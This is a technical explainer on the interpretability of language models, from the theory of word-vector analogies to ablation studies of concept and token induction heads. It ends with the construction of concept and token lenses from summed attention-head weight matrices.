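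This equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so it cannot explain by itself why some analogies work. It does identify the quantities that must be small or cancel out for an analogy to work. Allen and Hospedales calculated these quantities for the king and queen example on a small corpus, and the total error was smaller for "queen" than for other candidates. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence beyond this. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because P(j | queen, man) has to be estimated from passages in which all three words occur close together.

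Getting from PMI rows to short vectors also requires assuming that the compression roughly preserves sums. A least-squares compression does so exactly. Word2vec's compression is non-linear, and Allen and Hospedales assume the property without proving it. They also point out that compression can create false analogies. If the error is large but lies in directions that the compression discards, the short vectors form a parallelogram even though the full rows do not. The same could happen with any map that lowers the rank of a hidden state. An analogy that succeeds only after such a map shows that the remaining subspace supports the arithmetic, but not whether the discarded mismatch was meaningful.

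### Next-token prediction

Word2vec's pair counts don't describe next-token prediction, but the last step of a language model has a similar form:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum over all tokens z of exp(f(x) · g(z)))

Here f(x) is the final hidden state for context x, and g(y) is the vector for token y in the matrix that turns hidden states into scores. Comparing two tokens in the same context gives

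f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = log( p(king | x) / p(queen | x) )

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a model of text based on hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, and the next token, "king" or "queen", determines both.

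Their first result resembles the theory of word vectors. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female do not depend on the other concepts. Then the offsets king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context, so they have the same projection onto the subspace that those hidden states span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but this is a strong condition for language, where the odds of male against female differ between rulers and nurses.

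The second result comes from the training procedure and does not require equal odds. Some contexts do fix gender, and there the model should give the wrong gender a probability of zero. A formula built from exponentials can only approach zero, so training keeps lengthening the offsets. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem, with one hidden state f₁ for "female" and another f₀ for "male". For each pair of tokens that differ only in gender, the offset Δ from male to female contributes

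exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

to the training loss. Every pair has the same loss, and gradient descent on it turns Δ towards a direction that depends only on f₁ and f₀. All the gender offsets thus become parallel in the limit, wherever they start. If training also adjusts f₁ and f₀, and all the vectors start out at right angles with equal lengths, then f₁ − f₀ ends up parallel to the offsets as well.

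These proofs rely on several idealisations. They assume that each combination of concepts has its own token, so the token identifies the concepts. The main theory also assumes that training covers every combination and every context. The gradient-descent theorems address only the isolated subproblem, whereas a real model learns many conflicting predictions at once. In simulations with three to seven concepts and complete data, offsets for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or higher. Offsets were still roughly parallel in further simulations with incomplete data.

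Jiang and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7b. They averaged the differences between the hidden states of matching sentences in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and compared the result with offsets between tokens for 27 concepts. Matching concepts aligned more closely than unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations.

The theory's scope is a more serious limitation for questions about word meaning. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the next-token formula applies only to the hidden state just before the final matrix. It gives no reason to expect parallel offsets in, say, layer 15 of 32. It also covers only single tokens, not words such as "cardinals" that span several. The survey reports separate evidence that linear relations emerge in language models for facts whose parts often occur together in the training data, but not for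 rare ones, similar to the contrast between capitals and currencies in word2vec.

### Fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, begin with the structure of the vectors themselves and leave open how training produces it. They hypothesise that a hidden state is a sum of filler-role bindings. A filler is a piece of content and a role is the position it occupies, so the sequence 2, 1, 7 consists of the bindings (2, first), (1, second) and (7, third). Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Binding them means forming the table f ⊗ r of all products of a coordinate of f with a coordinate of r. The hidden state is then

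h = W(f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third) + b

where W is a linear map and b a constant vector. The binding is needed because a plain sum of the three fillers would be the same for 2, 1, 7 and 7, 1, 2.

Analogies follow by cancellation. Replacing the 1 in the sequence 3, 1, 0 with a 5 leaves the first and third bindings unchanged, so subtracting the old hidden state from the new one gives

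h(3, 5, 0) − h(3, 1, 0) = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_second)

The terms for 3 and 0 and the constant b cancel. Replacing 1 with 5 in 2, 1, 7 produces the same difference, so h(2, 1, 7) − h(3, 1, 0) + h(3, 5, 0) = h(2, 5, 7). The algebra is the same in the attribute model, where PMI is a sum of one term per attribute. In both models, an offset is constant if the vector is a sum and the relation changes only certain terms, always in the same way.

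Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The right sequence ranked first in 99.2% of analogies. They left the input sequences among the candidates, so this result avoids the main weakness of the word2vec test. But the task is artificial and almost requires the network to store each position separately.

For natural language, they used 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They took sentence vectors from three embedding models, which produce one vector per text, and from three language models, using the last layer's hidden state at the full stop. They then fitted a sum of three bindings (subject, verb and object) to these vectors. The table gives R², the share of the variation between sentences that the fitted sum reproduces, measured on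 sentences held out from the fit.

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because training never optimised the full stop to represent a sentence. The sum leaves about a quarter to a third of the variation unexplained, even though the sentences differ in only three words.

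The fit is also weaker evidence for fillers and roles than it appears. The filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for only 82 words, and there were more role dimensions than roles. With that many dimensions, W can map "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" to two unrelated vectors. R² therefore measures how closely a sum of three parts approximates the hidden state, and any such sum produces analogies. Showing that the two uses of "linguist" share a filler requires a different test. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory one, withholding some filler-role pairs from the fit, and report that it generalised to them.

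### Relations that one offset can express

All these explanations concern relations such as royalty or gender, where a constant offset is possible. For some other relations it is impossible, whatever the training data. A constant offset r expresses a relation if v_y = v_x + r whenever x stands in that relation to y. Applying this equation to several pairs at once gives the following constraints.

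| Kind of relation | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, in one direction | Greece → Athens, China → Beijing | No contradiction |
| Symmetric | hot → cold, cold → hot | r = −r, so r = 0 |
| Cyclic | Monday → Tuesday → … → Monday | 7r = 0, so r = 0 |
| Transitive | Paris → France, France → Europe, Paris → Europe | r + r = r, so r = 0 |
| Many-to-one | Chicago → Illinois, Springfield → Illinois | "Chicago" and "Springfield" have the same vector |

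In the symmetric case, the same offset r must work in both directions. Going from "hot" to "cold" gives r = v_cold − v_hot, and going back gives r = v_hot − v_cold, so r must equal −r. Only the zero vector does, so "hot" and "cold" would have to share a vector. This fits Peterson and colleagues' finding that offsets could not capture contrasts. The "opposite" category in the word2vec test avoids this problem because its relation is one-way: each pair runs from a plain word to one with a negative prefix, such as "ethical" to "unethical".

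Nearest-neighbour scoring does not require exact equality, so the size of the error matters too. Let D be the distance between "hot" and "cold". A single offset used in both directions must miss the right answer by at least D in one of them, because the two true differences are 2D apart. Returning the input word would do no worse. For two cities in the same state at distance D from each other, a shared offset must miss the state by at least D/2 for one of them. If the cities are close together compared with the gaps between states, the nearest neighbour can still be the correct answer to "which state is Chicago in?" The reverse question has several correct answers but only one computed point, which helps explain why accuracy on American cities fell sharply when Linzen reversed the questions.

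A linear map can remove the obstacle for many-to-one relations. For cities and their states, it has to send the difference between "Chicago" and "Springfield" to zero while keeping Illinois apart from Texas. Similarly, "apple" and "athlete" share the first letter "a", and a map that keeps only the first letter sends all such words to the same point, as the relation requires. Arithmetic on the mapped vectors then can't recover the original word. If a map keeps only the state, it also sends "Chicago" and "Illinois" to the same point, so the offset between them is zero.

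No linear map helps with symmetric relations. The mapped vectors obey the same equations, so the mapped offset also equals its own negative, so it must be zero. Satisfying the relation exactly therefore requires mapping "hot" and "cold" to the same point, which removes the contrast the offset was meant to represent.

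## Ablation experiments that separate two kinds of copying heads

Concept induction heads are hard to tell apart from token induction heads in ordinary text, because copying "windowpane" by its meaning and copying it token by token produce the same result. The two methods give different results in tasks like translation, where copying the tokens of "pommes de terre" cannot produce "potatoes".

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues searched for both kinds of head in the open models Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They scored every head on each kind of copying, then disabled the top-scoring heads to see which tasks failed.

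### Scoring heads with "waxwing"

The tokenizer splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test puts these tokens after a run of random ones, starts a new line, and repeats the sequence as far as "w". A corrupted copy of the prompt has the same second line, but its first line consists of other random tokens. Here is a shortened version with invented random tokens:

| Prompt | First line | Second line |
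|---|---|---|
| Clean | table, seven, of, w, ax, wing | table, seven, of, w |
| Corrupted | lamp, who, green, run, so, four | table, seven, of, w |

In the clean prompt, the model can find the continuation in the first line. In the corrupted prompt, there is nothing to copy. To score one head, the researchers

1. ran the model on the clean prompt and saved the head's output at "of", the last random token before "w";
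2. ran it on the corrupted prompt, replacing that head's output at "of" with the saved one and changing nothing else;
3. moved on to the next position, "w", and read off the probability of "ax" as the next token;
4. subtracted the probability of "ax" in the corrupted run without the replacement.

The concept copying score is the average of this difference over 1,024 concepts:

concept score = average of [ P(second token, with the head's output patched in) − P(second token, corrupted run) ]

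The concepts are subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", so they are names rather than ordinary words like "waxwing". The group's earlier work suggested that models treat both kinds of word similarly.

Scoring "ax" rather than "w" distinguishes the two kinds of head, since either kind would make "w" more likely. Both prompts already contain "w" on the second line, so a head that had fetched only "w" would add almost nothing to the score. If a head's output makes "ax" more likely one position later, the head must have carried information about more of the word than the next token.

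The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the change in probability of the first random token at the patched position. Random tokens have no joint meaning, so a head can score well only by copying tokens.

A head might also raise the probability of "ax" because it copies several tokens at a time, whatever they are. Feucht and colleagues tested this by measuring each head's effect on the probability of the second token in a random sequence. Some heads did raise it, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. Copying of this kind therefore probably doesn't explain the strongest heads' effect on names.

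The score identifies heads that handle familiar words as units, but it does not establish that they copy meaning. A head that carried the complete spelling of "waxwing", and nothing about birds, would also raise the probability of "ax". Other experiments have to show what those units contain.

### Small effects and a bias towards early layers

Head 14.1 (head 1 in layer 14) has the highest concept score in Llama-2-7b, at only 0.0011, which means that restoring its output raises the probability of the second token by an average of 0.11 percentage points. The next head scores about a tenth as much, so most of the ranking depends on differences of around 0.0001 or less.

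A small score is partly to be expected, because the patch restores only one head out of 1,024 while the others still process a corrupted prompt. The head's output also enters the residual stream at "of", but the model predicts "ax" at "w", so a head in a later layer has to carry the information between them. A small score is therefore compatible with the head having an important role in ordinary text, but doesn't demonstrate that it has one.

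Feucht and colleagues report that the top 16 concept heads cluster in the early-to-middle layers, while the top token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the four best concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17. At least part of this difference in depth could come from the way the two scores work. A head can get a concept score above zero only if a later layer moves its output to the next position. This is impossible for a head in the final layer, and a head in one of the last few layers has few later layers that could do it. The token score has no such restriction, since it is measured at the position that the head writes to.

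The two scores pick out different heads. They are negatively correlated across heads in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. If both measured a general ability to copy, they would be positively correlated.

### Attention to last tokens

The scores measure what heads write. Attention patterns show where heads read, so they provide a partly separate check. A token head about to copy "windowpane" should attend to "window", the next token to be copied. A head that copies the whole word should attend to "ane", the last of its three tokens, because that is the first position where the model has processed the whole word.

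Feucht and colleagues measured both kinds of copying heads on repeated random sequences. Their last-token matching score is a head's attention to the final token of the upcoming name, and their next-token matching score is its attention to the next token of a random sequence. They weighted attention by the length of each value vector, because heads often attend mostly to an unimportant token at the start of the text and copy almost nothing from it.

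In Llama-2-7b, concept copying scores correlated with last-token attention at r = 0.44, and token copying scores correlated with next-token attention at r = 0.63. Both correlations were significant, as were those in the other three models. Squaring the Llama-2-7b correlations shows that last-token attention accounts for only about 19% of the variation in concept scores, and next-token attention for about 40% of the variation in token scores. Feucht and colleagues describe the scatterplots as noisy.

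The concept result is weaker partly because a name has several plausible ends. After "window" and "p", a model may already predict "windowpane", so a head can spread its attention over the last two tokens. Some heads also copy both tokens and concepts. Head 11.2 has the third-highest token score in Llama-2-7b, yet it attends to "ane" in the windowpane example. Head 13.23 is a top concept head that also attends noticeably to next tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", which may be a token or a word.

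### Removing the heads

If the top concept heads carry meaning, disabling them should harm performance on tasks that require meaning but not on other tasks. To test this, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list of their counterparts that stopped after the number 10. The model had to supply the last entry. In one translation example, the French list ends in "saumons", so the answer is "salmon". Other tasks used synonyms, antonyms or changes of capitalisation. In two further tasks, the second list repeated the first, using either English words or strings of random tokens.

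The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so they left out pairs of different words that begin with the same token, which a token head could have solved by copying. Each task had 1,024 prompts.

The researchers disabled heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output at every position with its average over 1,024 random documents. This disturbs later layers less than the simpler method of setting the output to zero, because those layers normally receive some output from each head. The researchers ablated more and more heads in order of concept score, then repeated the procedure in order of token score.

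In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Changing capitalisation | Little effect | Little effect |

The first two rows together are stronger evidence than either alone, because a difference in task difficulty cannot explain both. If translation were simply more fragile than random copying, it would likely suffer more whichever heads were removed, but removing token heads hurts random copying more. When concept heads were removed, the gap between the two tasks was widest at about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's total.

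A model can still copy English words after either set of heads is removed, presumably because each kind of head can do the task alone. The model can reproduce "coat" from its meaning or from its token. Removing both sets at once and checking whether English copying then fails would test this explanation directly.

The ablation shows that semantic tasks, including translation, depend on the concept heads, but it does not show what those heads contribute. A model must also infer from the list that the task is translation, and other heads help with that. In both Llama models, the top concept head also has the highest score as a function vector head, one whose output sets the task, and removing function vector heads damages translation too. The ablation covers every position in the prompt, so it could have disrupted how the model reads the French words as well as how it copies. Patching gives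 better evidence about what the concept heads carry.

### Paraphrase in place of copying

Feucht and colleagues also asked models to copy whole sentences. They supplied an ornate literary sentence twice and let the model write it a third time. The intact Llama-2-7b reproduced it word for word. With the top 32 token heads removed, about 3% of its heads, it wrote a paraphrase instead:

| Original | With 32 token heads removed |
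|---|---|
| "my comments to his lines" | "my comments on his lines" |
| "in many cases have caught myself" | "I have caught myself many times" |
| "a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" | "from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light" |

The paraphrase also leaves out "not without pleasure". Otherwise it keeps the sense and much of the vocabulary, but changes the wording and order.

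Code gave a similar result. Llama-3-8b was supposed to copy a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Without its top token heads, it wrote an equivalent single line with a different construction. None of the other three models produced a correct equivalent. Llama-2-7b also wrote a single line, but it wasn't equivalent to the loop.

The researchers compare this behaviour to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. People with the condition often understand a printed word but say a related one. John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient in 1966 who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". Psychologists explain such errors with a dual-route model of reading, in which one route converts letters into sounds and the other goes from the whole word to its meaning. If only the second route works, a reader can reach the right meaning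 and still choose the wrong word. People with surface dyslexia have the opposite problem and must sound words out.

The analogy gave the two routes in language models their name, but it is loose. The patient's errors replaced one word with another. The models mostly rephrase at the level of phrases and only occasionally substitute synonyms, as Feucht and colleagues point out on the project's website. The result shows that exact copying depends on the token heads more than preserving the gist does. It doesn't show that the concept heads alone produce the paraphrase, because paraphrasing also requires grammar and a sense of what the passage is about, which many parts of the network can supply.

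The examples are also few, and there is no measurement of how often ablated models preserve the meaning. Some outputs are much less orderly. When Llama-2-7b had to repeat a whole English word list without its top 32 token heads, it wrote sentences containing the listed words. Llama-3-8b copied the words but dropped the numbers, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words. The high scores for English copying in the ablation test therefore depend partly on the prompt, which already contains copies of nine of the ten words, so the model has to supply only one.

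### Differences between words and models

The two kinds of head should differ least on single-token words, because the next token is then the whole word. Feucht and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7b ablations with 256 prompts per task and words of a fixed length. For single-token French words, removing concept heads harmed translation less than before, so token heads may help with meaning in these cases. The two sets of heads still had different effects, and the difference was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

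The pattern also varies between models. In all four, removing concept heads does much more harm to semantic tasks than to surface tasks, but there are exceptions to the neat result in Llama-2-7b:

| Model | Training tokens | Departure from the Llama-2-7b pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | Changing capitalisation seems to rely on both kinds of head |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Removing concept heads also harms random copying |
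| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Removing token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms |

Pythia is the most serious exception, since ablating its token heads does not have the selective effect that the theory predicts. Capitalisation and English copying held up relatively well, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. Feucht and colleagues write that they have no good explanation, but they suggest that Pythia's two kinds of copying may still be partly fused because it was trained on far less text than the other models, at 0.3 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2-7b.

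Two other observations fit this suggestion. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b share more heads between their top token and concept rankings than the Llama models do. And in OLMo-2-7b's training checkpoints, some heads that became concept heads had high token scores earlier, as if they had started out copying tokens and specialised later. But this pattern was less clear in Pythia, and OLMo-2-7b has more overlap than Llama-2-7b despite training on twice as much text. The four models also differ in their data and tokenizers. Testing the explanation would require running the ablations on many checkpoints of one model to see whether the results separate as training continues.

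### Later tests

The closest thing to an independent replication is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models short passages about a technician whose pronoun is "he" and a customer whose pronoun is "she", then had them choose the pronoun for the technician. A model could retrieve the technician together with his pronoun, which the researchers treat as concept copying, or repeat the most recent pronoun, which they treat as token copying.

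They ranked heads in six instruction-tuned models by patching, using 50 examples for each kind of copying, and removed the top heads on 50 others. They also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, which shows whether losing that many heads would do damage in any case. For concept copying, the accuracies were:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
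|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In the two smaller OLMo models, a handful of heads accounted for most of the effect. The models chose between "he", "she" and "they", so an accuracy of 0.16 is well below the one-third expected from random guessing. This suggests that these models were systematically choosing a wrong pronoun, perhaps by repeating the customer's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected heads mattered no more than random ones. This fits poorly with the two-route account, because Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to one of the models in which Feucht and colleagues found the split.

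Removing token heads gave less clear results. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 72 of them lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 72 random heads also lowered it by 0.22. In OLMo-2-13B, removing 61 token heads made almost no difference. Trinley and colleagues conclude that token copying is spread over many heads with small effects. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this description well, since removing a single token head raised its accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Llama-3.1-8B also improved without its token heads. (The paper gives the gain as 0.40, but the accuracies it reports, 0.48 and 0.76, differ by only 0.28.) The researchers take these gains as a sign that the two routes compete, with token copying pulling the model towards the wrong pronoun.

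This experiment supports the general idea of separable routes better than it supports the original scores. Its "concept" is a link between an occupation and a pronoun, and each pronoun is a single token, so the experiment cannot test whether a head carries a multi-token word. With 50 test examples, each answer changes the score by two percentage points.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead of the finished model. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they ignored the prediction error wherever a pair of adjacent tokens repeated an earlier pair. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, including most of the reward for token induction. The resulting model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever showed strong next-token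 attention, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

The altered model's concept copying scores, however, were similar to those of the ordinary model. This is surprising because the altered training also weakens the incentive to copy whole words. When "waxwing" recurs in a new context, the training still rewards predicting "w" but no longer rewards predicting "ax" after it. The result suggests that concept heads can develop without a full set of strong token heads, even if some heads in OLMo-2-7b changed from one role to the other.

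The evidence is limited because the main comparison used one training run per condition, and some of the researchers also helped propose the two routes. Both models also translated poorly, with average accuracies of 6.1% for the altered model and 4.3% for the ordinary one. Şahin and colleagues show that the concept scores persist, but not that the heads behind them help the model process meaning.

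Other work from 2026 bears less directly on the split. *France or Spain or Germany or France*, a study of redundant disjunctions, examines how the Llama-2-7b induction heads found by Feucht and colleagues respond to repeated phrases. It reports the strongest attention when the wording of the second phrase matches the first, as one would expect of heads that copy tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorts a model's heads by what they read and copy, and describes its results as consistent with the two routes "from the outside". It observes the heads' behaviour and does not repeat the ablations.

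All these rankings are also limited because they score one head at a time. If several heads can do the same job, restoring or removing any one of them may have little effect, and none will rank highly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found this with ordinary token induction. Five heads that standard tests identify as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the improvement in predicting random text when it was repeated. Removing a larger group, which the researchers had selected using the model's weights, eliminated nearly all of the improvement, although the additional heads did almost nothing individually. Concept heads may have similar backups. If so, the highest-ranked heads are a reasonable place to start looking for word meaning, but a low score is weak evidence that a head carries none.

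## Turning head weights into a concept lens and a token lens

Disabling a head shows what a model loses without it. Researchers with a copy of the model can also use the head's weights to help interpret hidden states, by multiplying the weights by a hidden state and inspecting the result.

If a head puts all its attention on position j, its output reduces to

head output = O V xⱼ

If the head copies word meanings, this product should contain the part of xⱼ that the head would copy.

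### The formula

One head gives a narrow view, since its OV matrix preserves at most 128 of 4,096 directions. The slides by Feucht add another reason to combine heads, which is that the concept heads seem to work together. Feucht and colleagues therefore add up the OV matrices of the k highest-ranked concept heads:

L_C = sum over all heads (l, h) in C_k of O(l, h) V(l, h)

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in Llama-2-7b |
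|---|---|---|
| (l, h) | Head h in layer l | |
| C_k | The k heads with the highest concept copying scores | 80 heads |
| V(l, h) | The head's value matrix | 128 × 4,096 |
| O(l, h) | The head's output matrix | 4,096 × 128 |
| L_C | The concept lens | 4,096 × 4,096 |

Multiplying a hidden state x by the lens gives L_C x, another vector of 4,096 numbers. The token lens, L_T, is the same sum over T_k, the k heads with the highest token copying scores. (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses the name Concept Lens for a different method.)

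Feucht and colleagues also summed the OV matrices of all 1,024 heads as a control. If any large sum of OV matrices improved the arithmetic regardless of which heads were included, this control should do as well as the concept lens.

The sum is unweighted, so head 14.1, which has by far the highest concept score, counts for more in the lens only if its matrix happens to have larger entries. Heads can also cancel each other. If one head's OV matrix were the negative of another's, the two would sum to zero, even though each extracts something on its own. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads write the negative of what they read, perhaps to clear old information from the residual stream. Concatenating the 80 outputs would prevent cancellation, but the result would be 80 times as long as a hidden state.

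### Why 80 heads

The value k = 80 comes from the earlier research on copying. When Feucht and colleagues disabled concept heads in Llama-2-7b, the gap between translation and random copying was widest with about 80 heads disabled. In another experiment, they transferred the outputs of the top k concept heads from one translation prompt to another. The transfer was most effective at changing the model's output word when k was also about 80. The paper on vector arithmetic adopted this value for both lenses.

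Fixing k in advance removes one source of bias, since nobody chose 80 to make Athens − Greece + China come out as Beijing. However, the two experiments measured how many concept heads matter for copying and translation. The best number for reading a hidden state could be different, and so could the best number of token heads. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because most concept scores differ by tiny amounts and a new sample of names might well change which heads just make the top 80.

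### Heads from different layers

Suppose that two heads share a layer and both attend wholly to the same position. They read the same hidden state x, and the model adds their outputs:

O₁V₁x + O₂V₂x = (O₁V₁ + O₂V₂)x

The right-hand side is a two-head lens applied to x. Feucht and colleagues point out that when all of a lens's heads are in the same layer, its output is exactly the sum of the heads' outputs.

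This equality depends on two simplifications. The first is that all 80 heads put their full attention on the same token. In ordinary text, heads divide their attention among positions, so the lens shows what they would write in a situation that is unlikely and may never arise. The assumption is more realistic at the last token of a word, where concept heads tend to attend anyway, than at a comma.

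The second simplification is that the formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales each hidden state by a different factor. These factors would change how much each word contributes to a sum such as Athens − Greece + China.

A layer of Llama-2-7b has only 32 heads, so the top 80 must come from at least three layers and the exact case never applies to the full lens. Heads 13.23 and 14.1, for example, are both among the top concept heads. Let x₁₃, x₁₄ and x₂₀ be the hidden states that layers 13, 14 and 20 read at one position, and let M₁ and M₂ be the two heads' OV matrices. In a normal run with full attention, and still ignoring normalisation, the heads add

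M₁x₁₃ + M₂x₁₄

to the residual stream. Applying the lens at layer 20 gives (M₁ + M₂)x₂₀ instead. The difference is

M₁(x₂₀ − x₁₃) + M₂(x₂₀ − x₁₄)

Since every layer adds to the stream, x₂₀ − x₁₃ is everything that layers 13 to 19 wrote at this position. If none of this affects the two heads' output, the lens gives the same answer as the normal run. If those layers added more of the word's meaning in a form the heads can read, the lens usefully captures that too. But if later layers express the same meaning in other directions, M₁ would miss it or extract something else in its place.

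Summing heads across layers assumes that the layers share a format. Feucht and colleagues justify this mainly by noting that such sums had worked in earlier research on function vectors. They suggest that the method may work because representations in a transformer's intermediate layers are interchangeable. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote. To move information to new directions, a layer would have to cancel the old version and write a new one, which takes up capacity and often brings no benefit.

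*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports "representational drift", meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. The top concept heads are fairly close together, in the early-to-middle layers, but drift is still a problem because researchers apply the lens at every layer of the model. Comparing this lens with lenses that are each built from a single layer would show how much combining heads from different layers matters.

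### Removing spelling from a sum

A variation on the earlier toy example shows how adding heads can correct an analogy. The first two coordinates again stand for the country and whether the name is a capital, and the third stands for spelling.

| Word | Vector | Distance from the computed point | Distance without spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | (0, 0, 3) | 5.20 | 1.41 |
| Athens | (0, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 1.00 |
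| China | (1, 0, 1) | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Beijing | (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.50 | 0 |

The computed point is

Athens − Greece + China = (0 − 0 + 1, 1 − 0 + 0, 0 − 3 + 1) = (1, 1, −2)

Its Euclidean distance is √(1² + 0² + 2²) = 2.24 from Athens and √(0² + 0² + 2.5²) = 2.50 from Beijing. The nearest word is therefore Athens, which is wrong and already appears in the question. The usual word2vec rule would have hidden this failure by excluding Athens from the candidates.

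Now take two attention heads with a head dimension of 1. One copies only the first coordinate, turning (x, y, z) into (x, 0, 0), and the other copies only the second, giving (0, y, 0). With the first head alone, the computed point becomes (1, 0, 0), and China and Beijing tie because both vectors also become (1, 0, 0). With the second head alone, Athens and Beijing tie. The sum of the two OV matrices keeps both coordinates and drops the third:

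(x, y, z) → (x, y, 0)

This two-head concept lens maps the computed point to (1, 1, 0), the same point it maps Beijing to. A token lens made from a head that copies only the third coordinate maps the computed point to −2, and the nearest word is again Athens, at 0.

The analogy can work even if the lens only shrinks the spelling coordinate. If the lens halves this third coordinate, the computed point is 1.25 from Beijing and 1.41 from Athens. In this example, any reduction to less than two-thirds of the original size is enough. The real lens uses 80 heads, which together can preserve far more directions than one head does, so it may improve the arithmetic by shrinking some directions relative to others without removing them.

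The example assumes that meaning and spelling have separate coordinates and that each head reads exactly one of them. In a real model, V can read from one set of directions while O writes to another, so L_C x need not resemble x. The analogy test still works as long as the lens is also applied to the candidates. But "concept subspace" becomes ambiguous, since it could mean the directions the heads read from or the ones they write to.

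Errors like the one in the table also occur in practice. On tasks where the lenses do less well, such as present participles, Feucht and colleagues found that the wrong answer was often one of the words in the question. Leftover spelling is one possible cause. The true offsets may also differ too much from each other, in which case removing spelling would not help.

### Using weights without training

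Researchers more often look for information in hidden states by training a probe, a small model that predicts a label from a hidden state. To find nationality, for example, they would collect words labelled by country and train the probe to predict those labels. The lens needs no training of its own because it is computed entirely from the language model's existing weights.

The concept lens cannot memorise the test pairs, since nobody fitted it to them. This is a considerable advantage with so few examples. The common-capitals category of the word2vec test contains only 23 capital-country pairs, whereas a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A matrix fitted to those pairs could almost certainly put the 46 words anywhere, making every analogy correct even if someone had paired the capitals and countries at random. The researcher would need other pairs to find out whether the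 matrix had learned anything general.

The lens is also more closely connected to the model's behaviour than a probe, which can succeed by using information that the model does not use. The matrices in the lens come from heads that the model does use, and the ablations showed that translation gets worse without them.

But because the lens is untrained, it is not optimised for extracting meaning. A trained map could give more weight to useful heads and less to the rest, or correct for drift between layers. The lens takes everything that the selected heads copy, including things other than word meaning. Head 14.1, for instance, also has the strongest effect of any head on which task Llama-2-7b carries out. Failures are therefore hard to interpret, because if the lens cannot recover a relation, the hidden state may lack it, or may contain it in directions that these heads do not copy or that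 cancel in the sum.

The lens also depends partly on data. Feucht and colleagues needed 1,024 names, and the correct second token of each, to rank the concept heads. The names influenced which matrices were summed, but not their values. A lens built from heads chosen using names of people and places might work better for capital cities than for verbs. Ranking the heads again on a sample of common verbs would be a simple way to check.

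### Reading "cardinals" through the lens

The output of the lens is still a list of 4,096 numbers. To turn it into words, Feucht and colleagues use the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies a model's final step early. Hidden states at earlier layers have the same length as the last one, so the model's conversion into token scores works on them too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the formula as

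scores at layer ℓ = W_U · normalise(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row per vocabulary token. Each score is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with that token's row, and the readout lists the tokens with the highest scores.

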